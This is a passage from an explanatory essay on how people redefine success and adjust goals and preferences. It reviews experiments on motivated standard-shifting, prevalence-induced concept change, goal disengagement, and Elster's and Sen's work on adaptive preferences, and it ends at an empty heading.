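If professors define good work differently, many of them can be right. Suppose the job involves several unrelated skills, and each professor judges her work by the skill she is best at. Half of all professors are above the median in any one skill, so the share who are above it in at least one of n skills is

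1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

This comes to 75 per cent for two skills and about 94 per cent for four. Real skills tend to go together, so it would take more than four to reach 94 per cent. The professors in this example disagree only about which skill matters, and none of them is mistaken about how well she teaches or writes.

David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg tested this explanation in 1989. They found that people rated themselves above their peers mainly on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sensitive, and much less on narrow traits, such as being thrifty. They then varied how many criteria people could use to judge themselves. People were more willing to say that a trait described them when they had more criteria to choose from, whether the trait was good or bad. A wish to look good cannot explain why they accepted more bad traits. When people judge whether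 they have a trait, they may simply search for an example, and they are more likely to find one if more things count.

In the last experiment, some people listed their own criteria before rating themselves, which made no difference to their ratings. Others had to use a list written by someone with different strengths, and they rated themselves lower. Thinking carefully about a definition was therefore not enough to lower people's ratings.

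*Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995) reports five further studies in which people who rated themselves differently on a trait also associated it with different behaviour. For example, people who called themselves dominant tended to emphasize the desirable side of dominance.

People's definitions of success can match their strengths even if the definitions never changed. A student who has always thought that understanding matters more than marks will probably spend her time on understanding and become good at it, so her strengths come to fit her definition. To rule this out, researchers have to assign strengths to participants.

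### Job criteria that follow the candidate

In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied how people assess job applicants. In one of their experiments, the applicant for chief of police was either a man or a woman. Some evaluators read about an applicant who was streetwise but had little formal education, and others about one who was well educated but had little street experience. Evaluators gave more weight to whichever qualities the man had, but did not do the same for the woman. They changed their view of what the job required, although they did not think the man was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record.

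Evaluators who adjusted the criteria to favour the man also saw themselves as more objective. In another experiment, evaluators committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the preference for men disappeared.

A much larger replication produced a different pattern. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined materials from the police chief experiment and a later one. They noted that the original experiments had used small samples and were more than 15 years old. This time male evaluators favoured the woman, especially when the researchers had made them feel objective. Female evaluators favoured the man, but this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

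The original finding about discrimination therefore did not hold up, but people still shifted their criteria. Those who saw themselves as highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the woman, the reverse of what Uhlmann and Cohen had reported. People may define a good police chief to fit whichever candidate they want to favour, and which candidate they favour may have changed since 2005.

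The replication also gives a reason to doubt that these evaluators changed their minds about the job. Evaluators who had taken part in similar studies or who strongly rejected sexism were more likely to favour the woman. Tierney and colleagues think that many men were trying not to appear sexist. If so, some evaluators may have given criteria they expected the researchers to approve of, without believing the job required them. Men whose self-image had just been threatened favoured the woman less than men whose self-image had just been bolstered, which suggests that self-protection also plays some part. The researchers call their explanation of that result highly speculative.

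### Stretching uncertain facts

A person can also keep her criteria but adjust her reading of the facts. Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished between factors that people think they should consider and factors that they want to consider but know they should not. He proposed that the second kind influences a judgment more when the first kind is vague, and two studies in different settings supported this.

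Suppose a manager has to visit one of two clients and should go where she expects to make more sales. One client is in a dull industrial town and will probably buy £50,000 worth of goods. The other is in Paris, where she would love to spend a weekend. If she knows that the Paris client will buy £45,000 worth, she has to go to the industrial town or admit that she is choosing the weekend. If she knows only that the Paris client will buy between £30,000 and £60,000 worth, the midpoint is still £45,000, but she can tell herself that £55,000 is a reasonable guess. By that estimate, going to Paris still serves her goal of making the most sales.

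She could not plausibly guess £80,000. *Stretching the Truth*, a later paper on what people tell others about uncertain facts that only they know, found the same limit. In its four experiments, people with a reason to mislead shaded their reports, but did so less when the facts were less vague, even if lying would have paid just as well. This resembles Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning.

Hsee suggested that people stretch facts partly to justify a choice to themselves. If the manager were only trying to persuade her boss, she could keep an accurate estimate in mind while reporting a higher one. But if she believes the higher figure herself, she will be surprised when the client buys £45,000 worth, and may plan next year's sales on a number she had no good reason to expect.

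### Targets that rise and fall

People also change their standards openly, between one attempt and the next. A person's aspiration level is the result they currently treat as the line between success and failure. In 1944 Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed experiments on how people set this level. In a typical experiment, a person does a task, learns their score, says what they will aim for next time, and tries again. People generally raise their target after reaching it and lower it after missing it. Researchers later applied the same idea to organizations.

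Lewin and his colleagues explained the choice of target by weighing the appeal of success against the unpleasantness of failure. In modern notation, a person picks the target with the highest value of

(chance of success × value of success) − (chance of failure × cost of failure).

Harder targets are more satisfying to reach and less embarrassing to miss, but people are less likely to reach them. The following figures illustrate this for the chemistry student before and after she gets 62.

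| Target | Value of reaching it | Cost of missing it | Chance of success, before | Total, before | Chance of success, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 1.0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 70 | 5 | 4 | 60% | 1.4 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 | 30% | 1.6 | 10% | −0.8 |

A student who aims for 80 before an exam may aim for 60 after falling short, only because she now thinks her chances are lower. She still values each possible mark as much as before. A lower target after a failure is therefore weak evidence of motivated change, since someone who is only updating her expectations will lower it too.

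A lower target might still be tempting because it is easier to reach. In *Attaining Satisfaction*, Cho and Johar (2011) tested whether people who reach a low target are as satisfied as people who reach a high one. They asked 134 students to invest an imaginary $5,400 in the shares of a foreign country, where a portfolio could return between 6 and 20 per cent in a month. Each student chose a target return and then picked three companies. The researchers told every student that her portfolio had beaten her target by a few hundredths of a percentage point. They gave some students only their result, and also reminded others of their target or of the possible range.

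| Average satisfaction (1 to 9) | Low target | High target |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 6.53 | 7.85 |
| Result and reminder of the range | 6.98 | 8.57 |
| Result and reminder of the target | 7.46 | 7.72 |

Students who had set a low target were less satisfied than those who had set a high one, although all of them had reached their target. Reminding students of their target removed the difference. Those who heard only their result answered much like those who heard about the range, so Cho and Johar concluded that people usually compare their result with the best they could have had. People with low targets were likewise more disappointed in the experiment from *On Averting Negative Emotion*.

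The students with high targets also received higher returns, so they had a good reason to be happier. The groups were also not fully random. Cho and Johar tried to lower some students' targets by telling them they would invest every month, but this had only a weak effect. They based the main analysis on the 77 students whose targets were as high or low as intended, though the results were the same when they included everyone.

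In a second experiment (177 people in the main analysis), participants set a target for a word puzzle and later read either that intelligence is fixed or that it can improve. The researchers again told everyone they had met their target. Among those who read that intelligence is fixed and heard only their result, average satisfaction was 3.99 for people with low targets and 6.97 for people with high targets. Among those who read that intelligence can improve, the averages were 5.40 and 5.89, a difference that could be due to chance. People who expect to do better later may find it easier to be content with a modest result now.

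Lowering the threshold for success doesn't seem to reliably make people feel successful, because they can still see the higher results. If the chemistry student decides that anything over 60 counts as doing very well, she still knows that some of her classmates got 85. Deciding that what she really wanted was to learn may work better, because there is no public ranking of how much each student learned.

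### Standards that move without a motive

People sometimes change what they count as an example of something even when they have nothing to gain by it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For others, that share fell to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

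This experiment had only 21 students in its analysis, but each made hundreds of judgments and the result has been easy to repeat. Levari and colleagues found it again when they warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when the change was sudden, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer dots blue. In another experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see milder faces as threats. People playing an ethics reviewer rejected more borderline research proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

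Range-frequency theory, a well-established theory of judgment, can explain these results without assuming any motive. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the most extreme items they have seen and partly by its rank among them. Suppose blueness runs from 0 to 1, and a person calls a dot blue if the average of its position and rank is above 0.5. When all shades are equally common, a dot at 0.4, slightly on the purple side, is bluer than 40 per cent of the others, so its average is 0.4 and she says it is not blue. When only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, the same dot is bluer than about 75 per cent of the others, so its average rises to about 0.58 and she calls it blue.

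Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe later work by Levari that supports this account. When he widened the range of colours while making the blue dots rarer, so that the borderline dots kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* repeated the colour result in two experiments and found that range-frequency theory could predict both its size and how it developed over time.

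The theory may be incomplete. Albrecht and Spektor point to studies in which the effect appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that people's existing ideas about a category also matter.

The same process could affect how people judge their own success. If the student's good marks become rare, she may start to count 65 as a good mark because it stands out among her recent results, even if she has no wish to spare her feelings. A lowered threshold therefore does not prove a motive, even when she applies it without noticing. The two explanations differ for unwelcome things, such as bad marks. A wish to feel successful should lead people to widen their idea of a good mark when good marks become rare, but gives them no reason to widen their idea of a bad mark when bad marks become rare. If the process is the same as with the dots, they should do both. The participants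 who saw threats in mild faces widened their idea of a threat, although few people would want to see more threats.

### Committing to a standard first

The experiments on traits, job applicants and sales forecasts all depend on vagueness, because people have little room to adjust a narrow definition or a precise fact. Setting the standard in advance should also limit adjustment. It did in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, but Tierney and colleagues' replication did not include that part.

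Better evidence comes from an experiment that Charles Ebersole reported in 2019 and Tierney and colleagues later reanalysed. Parents and people who expected to have children read about two studies that compared day care with care at home, using different methods and reaching different conclusions. Some participants had to say which method they thought was more valid before they learned the results. The others learned the results first and tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted what they already believed. Participants who had committed to a method beforehand did not show this bias.

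The experiment also tested whether people judge evidence by what they believe or by what they want. Some participants thought that home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope that day care was just as good. People in this position had favoured whichever method supported their hopes in an earlier, smaller experiment by Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross, but in Ebersole's experiment they favoured whichever method supported their beliefs. Parents who had already chosen were no more biased than people who had not, although dissonance theory suggests that the parents had more to justify.

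So committing to a standard can prevent a shift even when wishful thinking is not the cause. The people who had not committed may even have been reasoning sensibly, because a surprising result is some reason to suspect the method that produced it. If writing down in October what "very well" means makes the student less inclined to reinterpret her goal, that does not show whether she would otherwise have reinterpreted it to feel better.

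Asking and paying students to be consistent did not stop them from changing their idea of blue in Levari and colleagues' experiment. The students couldn't check their answers because nobody told them which were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment online and, in one part of it, told people after each dot whether they had answered correctly. The analysis covered 51 people. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the borderline dots blue when they had no feedback, as before, but fewer when they had it.

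Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes now come from saying "blue" too readily, and become more cautious. Feedback thus reversed the shift in the standard instead of preventing it. Albrecht and Spektor found a similar effect in a small neural network that learned from correctly labelled examples. When one category was rare, the network missed 39 per cent of that category's members but hardly any of the common category's.

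Feedback had some lasting effect. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback kept their stricter standard when the feedback stopped. Only people who had not yet received feedback widened their idea of a rounded shape.

A person's standard for herself probably works best if she sets it before she knows what it will favour. The participants in Dunning and his colleagues' study wrote down their own criteria and still rated themselves just as highly, but they already knew their strengths. Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators committed to their criteria before they knew whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The chemistry student would be in a similar position if she decided in October, before she had a mark, what would count as doing well.

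## Long-run studies of people who adjust or abandon goals

Goals such as a successful career or good health last for decades and often become harder to reach, so people cannot fix a standard for them in advance as easily as the chemistry student can. Psychologists have followed people for months or years to see how they adjust such goals and whether doing so makes them better off.

### Changing the situation, then changing the goal

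Brandtstädter and Rothermund (2002), in *The Life-Course Dynamics of Goal Pursuit and Goal Adjustment*, describe two ways people respond when they fall short of a goal. At first they try to change the situation to fit the goal (assimilation). If that keeps failing, they begin to change the goal to fit the situation (accommodation). They may care less about the goal, lower their ambitions or find something good in how things have turned out.

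Suppose a keen runner notices in his fifties that his times are getting worse. He trains harder, then hires a coach. For a while the setback may make him want his old times back more. But each extra hour of training helps less than the last, and once he stops believing that he can run as fast as before, he starts to care less about it and turns to other things. On this account, reactance theory is right about the earlier stage, when people want a blocked goal more because they still think they can reach it, and the sour-grapes prediction is right about the later stage, when they stop thinking so and want it less.

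In an experiment that fits this order, 78 students solved anagrams shown on a screen among unrelated words. Partway through, some students began to get unsolvable anagrams. They remembered few of the surrounding words from the first of these and more from the later ones, as if they had concentrated harder and then let their attention wander. The result concerns only attention, though, and the students may have wanted to solve the anagrams just as much at the end.

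Brandtstädter and Rothermund argue that people cannot accommodate just by deciding to, since someone who resolves to give up a goal already wants it less. People hold on longest to goals central to their lives. They may never give these up, and may instead reinterpret them by changing what counts as reaching them. For example, an older woman who has always wanted to be intellectually capable may come to put less weight on quick thinking and more on experience and wisdom.

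The main evidence comes from two groups in Germany that were each followed for eight years. One had 735 people aged 30 to 59 at the start, and the other had 690 aged 54 to 78. People in the younger group rated 17 goals, such as physical fitness and satisfying friendships, by how important each was and how much control they had over it. Those who lost control over a goal tended to feel less in control of their lives in general, but the link was weaker among people who had also come to care less about that goal. This held for most of the goals, and the older group showed a similar pattern. Changes in importance and control were measured over the same eight years, so it is unclear which came first. The ratings measured how much people valued their goals, so they are better evidence of sour grapes than of reinterpretation.

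### Letting go and taking up something new

Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, separated two steps that accommodation combines, either of which a person can take without the other. Goal disengagement means giving up both effort and commitment, so a student who stops revising but still longs for a top mark has only half disengaged. Goal re-engagement means finding another goal, committing to it and starting work on it.

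In their questionnaire, people rate ten statements, from 1 (almost never true) to 5 (almost always true), about how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. Four are about letting go ("It's easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal") and six are about new goals ("I seek other meaningful goals"). Researchers who follow the two-process account usually measure flexibility instead, with 15 statements such as "I usually find something positive even when giving up something I cherish." Kappes and Greve (2024), in *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, point out that none of these 15 is about how easily people let go.

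Wrosch and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to let go of goals or take up new ones often reported higher well-being.

Later studies looked at health. In *Giving Up on Unattainable Goals*, Wrosch, Miller and colleagues (2007) asked 150 adults in Montreal which of seven health problems, such as migraines or chronic trouble sleeping, they had experienced in the past year. Participants reported about one on average, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on goal disengagement reported about 0.3 fewer. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression. Letting go may protect people from depression and so from illness, as the researchers propose, but depression may also make people less healthy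 and less able to let go.

*You've Gotta Know When to Fold 'Em* followed 90 adolescents for a year and measured their C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, three times. Levels rose more in those who had said at the start that they found it hard to let go of goals. Blood tests are stronger evidence than people's own descriptions of their health, but something else, such as a stressful home, could both raise inflammation and make goals harder to give up.

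Feeling bad may also help people let go of goals. In *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful*, Wrosch and Miller (2009) followed 97 girls aged 15 to 19 in Vancouver, most of them at high risk of depression, for 19 months. Those with more symptoms of depression at the start became better at letting go over the first year. Their initial symptoms accounted for 21 per cent of the differences in how fast this ability changed. Girls who improved more during that year had fewer symptoms later. As in dissonance theory, an unpleasant feeling seems to have led the girls to change their aims, but they gave up their goals openly.

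*Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients* reports that disruption to patients' goals during treatment lowered quality of life about half as much in those who gave up goals easily as in those who did not. Giving up goals easily did not reliably protect emotional functioning.

### What the studies show when combined

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,421 results from 235 studies. It reports average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people on one measure that is associated with variation on the other.

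| Average correlation with | Well-being | Distress | Progress on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.03 (not reliable) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Re-engagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (not reliable) |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

Flexibility is associated with about 11 per cent of the variation in well-being, and disengagement with only about 1 per cent of the variation in distress. Two earlier meta-analyses, covering 7,241 and 28,145 people, found correlations with well-being of 0.08 for disengagement, 0.19 for re-engagement and 0.32 for flexibility. Riddell and colleagues think that letting go of a goal removes a source of distress, while a new goal also gives people something to enjoy.

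People were more likely to disengage if they had received negative feedback about whether a goal suited them (0.45, from only three results) or were torn between continuing and quitting (0.36). Optimistic people were more likely to take up new goals (0.41) and to be flexible (0.58). Unpleasant feelings did not reliably predict disengagement, which casts some doubt on whether the finding about the girls in Vancouver applies more widely. Some of the people who gave up after negative feedback were probably learning from it rather than avoiding an unpleasant truth.

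Riddell and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as low to moderate. Results varied widely, there were signs that journals had favoured positive findings, and only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment. In those studies alone, the correlation between disengagement and distress was still −0.12, and the correlation between re-engagement and well-being was 0.29.

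### Whether adjusting goals makes people feel better

People who feel better may find it easier to let go of goals, or say that they do. *Goal Adjustment and Subjective Well-Being in Adulthood* tested both directions with 305 adults in Germany, who answered questionnaires three times at yearly intervals. People whose well-being rose also became more accommodating, but since both changes happened over the same two years, either could have caused the other. More informatively, people who accommodated more at the start gained more well-being later, but well-being at the start did not predict later changes in accommodation.

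Other studies have had different results. In Haase's (2021) two studies of young adults, those with higher well-being tended to become better at taking up new goals, but not at letting go of old ones. Rothermund and Brandtstädter (2003) found that people who accommodated more were less depressed at the time, but accommodation did not predict how their depression changed over eight years.

Letting go of goals easily can be a bad sign. In an online survey of 433 adults by Kappes and Greve, it correlated with less confidence in one's own abilities (−0.35) and fewer positive feelings (−0.32). They suggest that the questions about letting go may partly measure a tendency to give up too soon. Answers to those questions had a correlation of only 0.02 with flexibility, so the benefits of flexibility are not evidence that letting go is beneficial.

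All of these questionnaires also rely on self-reports. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) notes that most research measures how people generally react to blocked goals, not what they did about a particular one. When Wrosch and colleagues asked students in their 2003 study about specific goals they had abandoned, the students' general scores for letting go correlated at only 0.25 with how easy they said it had been to give up those goals.

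### Goals that people keep in name

These methods are poorly suited to finding goal reinterpretation. A student who has decided that 62 counts as doing very well does not think she has given up a goal, so she has nothing to report. In the Montreal study, the researchers excluded nine people who reported no goal they had to give up in the past five years. Some of these people may have been lucky or successful, but others may have changed what their goals meant and no longer thought of them as missed.

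People who scale back a goal are also hard to classify. The usual questionnaire covers "other new goals", but Riddell and colleagues count a reduced version of the original goal as one kind of re-engagement. They urge researchers to specify what a person has disengaged from. For instance, someone who takes up walking instead of running has dropped one goal but may still be pursuing the larger goal of exercise.

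The 305 German adults rated statements about lowering their aspirations, but the researchers combined these ratings with others about seeing the good side, comparing oneself with people who are worse off, and turning to new goals, because people who scored high on one tended to score high on the rest. The results therefore cannot show the effect of lowering aspirations alone. Also, people who say they lower their aspirations know that they do it, while people who have reinterpreted a goal may not realize they have.

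Ratings of importance are similarly limited because they don't show whether people have redefined a goal. *Flexible Goal Adjustment Predicts Well‐Being Before and After Retirement* reports that retired people rate professional goals as less important than working people do, but a retired teacher may also have changed her mind about what professional success is. Researchers could check for this by asking people what would count as reaching each of their goals, asking again years later, and comparing the answers.

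### Sound judgement or a missed chance

Lowering or dropping some aims can make sense, because a person who pursues an impossible goal keeps failing and has less time for everything else. Riddell and colleagues cite experiments in which people often made more progress towards a larger aim after giving up a smaller one that they could not reach. People who quit do not always lack confidence. *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people high in optimism and self-mastery gave up on unsolvable anagrams sooner if they had another task to turn to. Brandtstädter and Rothermund argue that being unable to let go of blocked goals is a central feature of some depression, and that great confidence in one's own abilities can make it worse by delaying the change.

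Reinterpretation can also be sound. An older woman who now values wisdom over quick thinking may understand intellectual ability better than she did at twenty.

Adjusting or abandoning a goal can be a mistake because people act on what they believe they can reach, and they may be wrong. Brandtstädter and Rothermund warn that people who overestimate the difficulty of a goal, or underestimate themselves, may limit their own development. People who have just failed also tend to underestimate how happy a later success would make them, which gives them a second reason to quit too early. The negative correlation between disengagement and progress is consistent with this concern, though poor progress also leads people to drop goals.

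Studies of well-being could easily miss what people lose by giving up goals they could have reached. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people give up a goal and each gains 1 point of well-being from the relief. Seventy of them could never have reached it, but the other 30 would have succeeded and gained 5 points each. A researcher who surveys the group finds that giving up raised well-being by 1 point on average. But the average gain would have been 1.5 points if all 100 had kept going, and 2.2 if only the 70 who couldn't succeed had quit.

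Riddell said in a Curtin University statement that the next step is to find out when people should persist and when they should change course. To do that, researchers need evidence from a source other than the person who gave up a goal about whether it was still within reach. The chemistry student's tutor, who thinks she could get 80 in a second exam, may judge her chances better than she does.

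## Adaptive preferences among people with few options

The long-run studies followed people who had a goal and then lost their chance of reaching it. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may never have formed the goal, so they have nothing to give up and no failure to explain. Philosophers and economists study these adaptive preferences largely because governments and charities need to know how well people live, and people who have come to want very little may say they are satisfied even when they live badly.

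### Elster's account

Elster starts from utilitarianism, the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping it away from them. Elster asks why satisfaction should decide what a society does when people tend to want only what they can get. He first answered this in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection edited by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams, and developed his answer in *Sour Grapes* a year later.

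Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with. In Elster's account, a causal process relieves the tension by making a person want those things less, and he gives Festinger's dissonance reduction as an example. The person does not direct this process, which Elster describes as taking place "behind my back".

Wants and options can also come to match in other ways. The examples below concern a woman in a village who says she does not want to live in the city.

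| Process | Why she has no wish to go |
|---|---|
| Adaptive preference | She could not afford to go, and wanting to go was painful |
| Learning | She tried the city and disliked it |
| Precommitment | She already loved the village, and bought land there so that she would not leave on a whim |
| Manipulation | Her landlord set out to turn her against the city |
| Character planning | She knew she could not go, and deliberately cultivated her pleasure in village life |
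| Wishful thinking | She has persuaded herself that city workers earn no more than she does |

In precommitment, the woman's preference leads her to restrict her options, while in adaptation the restriction comes first and shapes her preference. But Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation. For example, after twenty years on her land, she may love the village only because she cannot leave.

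Elster argues that people with few options come to want little because constant frustration would be unbearable. Landlords and rulers benefit from this, but he does not think their benefit explains it, and he doubts that rulers can deliberately produce such contentment.

Adaptation also tends to go too far. Elster thinks that where few people rise in society, the rest believe that nobody can, and fit their wants to this belief. They may then want less than they could get. Someone who deliberately shapes her character can match her wants more closely to what is possible, and usually does so by finding more to like in what she has instead of disparaging what she lacks.

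### A village, a city and back

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by checking whether a change in preferences reverses when the person's situation does. He takes his example from Sen, who pointed out that a farm labourer's reluctance to move to a city does not mean the labourer would always dislike it there.

Suppose a labourer prefers her village even though a factory would pay her more. A drought forces her to take the factory job, and after five years she prefers the city. Then the factory closes and she goes home.

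| What happened to her | Before leaving | After five years in the city | After some years back home |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learned what city life is like | Prefers village | Prefers city | Prefers city |
| She adapted to wherever she was | Prefers village | Prefers city | Prefers village |

When a person moves and comes to prefer her new life, she may have learned from experience or adapted to her surroundings. If she learned, Elster would give her later preference more weight, because she now knows both kinds of life. If she adapted, she would come to prefer whichever place she lived in, so her preferences cannot show which life is better for her.

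Elster acknowledges that the test has exceptions. Addictions can also persist after a return to the old situation, and a person may reverse her view because she has learned more. The labourer might come home to find that the village now has a clinic and a paved road, or notice for the first time how much she had missed her sisters.

Elster tentatively offers a second test, which does not require anyone to go back. Call a person's strict preferences P₁ when she has one set of options and P₂ when she has another. Her preferences pass if there are no two things x and y for which

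x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

The condition allows a preference to fade into indifference, since people do not need to make fine distinctions between things they can no longer have. It also allows a preference to emerge from indifference, but not to reverse completely. Suppose the labourer used to prefer farming by hand to farming with machines, but prefers machines after moving to the city, where she does no farming. Elster sees no reason why getting used to a city should reverse her preference. Learning could, however, because a few years in a factory may have taught her how much effort a machine saves. Some people who have learned therefore violate the condition, as well as those who have adapted.

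A third kind of evidence is easier to collect, since an interviewer can ask people what they want and cannot have. If someone wants to stay in the village and knows she is free to leave, necessity has not produced her wish. And if she wants many things out of her reach, Elster takes this as a sign that her wants in general, including those she can satisfy, have not shrunk to fit her options.

### The line between sour grapes and character planning

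Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they undermine autonomy, but he thinks a person can plan her character without losing autonomy. Both processes end with her wanting what she can get, so he needs a clear distinction between them. Colburn finds three versions of this distinction in Elster's work and rejects them all.

Planning has causes, just as adaptation does, so the difference between them can't be that only adaptation is a causal process. Another reading is that adaptation differs because it is unconscious. But people usually come to want food or sleep unconsciously too, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous.

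Elster also writes that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas planners act on preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife has come to believe that she should have only obedient desires. Because of this belief, she unknowingly suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A preference about what to prefer has shaped her wants, yet she seems less autonomous for it. Conversely, a woman who is always hungry might consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. She is planning, although hunger drives her to do it.

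Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarises the argument, someone with sour grapes changes her mind about a particular thing without reconsidering other things of that type, while a planner can also change the reasons behind her ranking. For example, a man who fails to get a job with long hours and high pay might say he would have hated the hours. If he still envies friends who work the same hours for the same pay, his view of this job is inconsistent with his other preferences. A planner would come to care more about free time in general, and would envy his friends less.

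David Zimmerman replied that this puts too much weight on the content of the preferences and misses some cases of sour grapes. He imagined a fox that cannot reach some vermilion grapes and convinces itself that all vermilion grapes are sour. The fox's views are consistent, but it still formed them for the same bad reason. Coherence may therefore be a useful sign but not the whole difference, and thorough self-deception would hide the difference.

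*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens and comes closer to goal reinterpretation. It argues that people make a mistake when they change what their reasons mean, or how much weight they give them, only because an option has gone. Suppose a woman wants a fuel-efficient car because she has a long drive to work, but then finds that she cannot buy it. Her drive is still the same, so she has no new reason to rank fuel efficiency below a handsome interior. She may sensibly buy a car with a handsome interior because it is the one she can get, but she would be mistaken to conclude that fuel efficiency had never mattered much.

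A preference that someone deliberately adopts may not be a genuine desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like useless accessories so that he can sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car fitted with all of them. He remembers why he came to like them and does not act on the preference. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. If he is right, a villager who remembers deciding to love her village may find that she no longer loves it as soon as she can afford to leave.

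### Satisfaction as a measure of how well people live

Elster used the Industrial Revolution to show how adaptation can mislead a utilitarian. Suppose industry makes people richer but also makes them want more. The figures below illustrate his argument, and each is the total satisfaction of everyone in the society.

| Way of life | Judged by pre-industrial wants | Judged by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
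| Pre-industrial | 10 | 3 |
| Industrial | 6 | 7 |
| Industrial, with wider prosperity | 8 | 9 |

Before industry arrives, people have the life they like best, with a satisfaction of 10. Afterwards their satisfaction is only 7, because they can now imagine wider prosperity and want it. They would still refuse to go back, because with their new wants their satisfaction with the old life would be 3.

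A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction must conclude that industry made things worse, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 7. One who looks only at how people rank the options can't reach an answer, because the two rankings are opposite. Elster accepts neither result. He argues that some loss of satisfaction can be worth it when people stop adapting to a narrow life and start forming wants of their own, and that nobody would want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

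Satisfaction can also fall in real life as opportunities improve. *The American Soldier*, a large study of servicemen published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that men who saw others promoted on fair grounds may instead have stopped suppressing their own wish for promotion. The finding fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require asking the men separately what they wanted and what they expected.

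Elster is mainly concerned with whether people's wants are their own. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with how people live. One can set out their argument in five steps:

1. People who live with severe deprivation for a long time often come to want less.
2. People who want less can be satisfied with less, so a deprived person may report as much satisfaction as a well-off one.
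3. Bad health, lack of schooling and lack of freedom make a life worse, even for someone who has stopped minding them.
4. A good measure of how well people live should register whatever makes their lives worse.
5. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure.

Sen and Nussbaum conclude that governments should look at people's capabilities, meaning the things they are actually able to do and be, such as reading, staying healthy or taking part in politics.

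Surveys can test the first two steps, which are claims about psychology, but they cannot establish the third, which is a claim about value. Sen and Williams defend it in their introduction to the 1982 collection by pointing out that a person under a harsh regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have too little experience of it for the idea to occur to her. It would be strange to conclude that freedom has no value for her, or that it would become valuable only when she first wished for it.

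Critics worry that the third step lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. A woman who has the right to vote, for example, may choose not to. This answers part of the worry, but somebody still has to decide which capabilities governments should secure.

### The widows and widowers of Singur

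Sen's best-known evidence for the first two steps is a health survey of Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried it out in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, and R. B. Lal and S. C. Seal published the results in 1949. Widowers were far more likely than widows to describe their own health as poor or indifferent. Sen argued that widows in India were often badly deprived, so their answers probably showed that they had come to accept their condition, not that they were healthier.

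The surveyors asked about health, not about what the widows wanted from life or how satisfied they were, so the answers support the idea of an adapted aim only indirectly. A widow may have wanted better health as much as anyone but had a lower idea of what normal health was. She may also have thought it improper to complain to an official, or a male relative may have answered for her. Widows and widowers may also have differed in age, because wives were usually younger than their husbands and widowers found it easier to remarry. Testing Sen's reading would require medical examinations of the same people, to see whether widows and widowers in equally bad health described it differently.

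Sen later pointed to a similar pattern across Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported little illness. This makes it hard to treat self-reported health as a measure of actual health. But people in Kerala also had more schooling and saw doctors more often, so they may have known more about their illnesses. Someone who doesn't know that her constant tiredness is anaemia may report no illness without having given up a wish to be healthy.

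### Three replies

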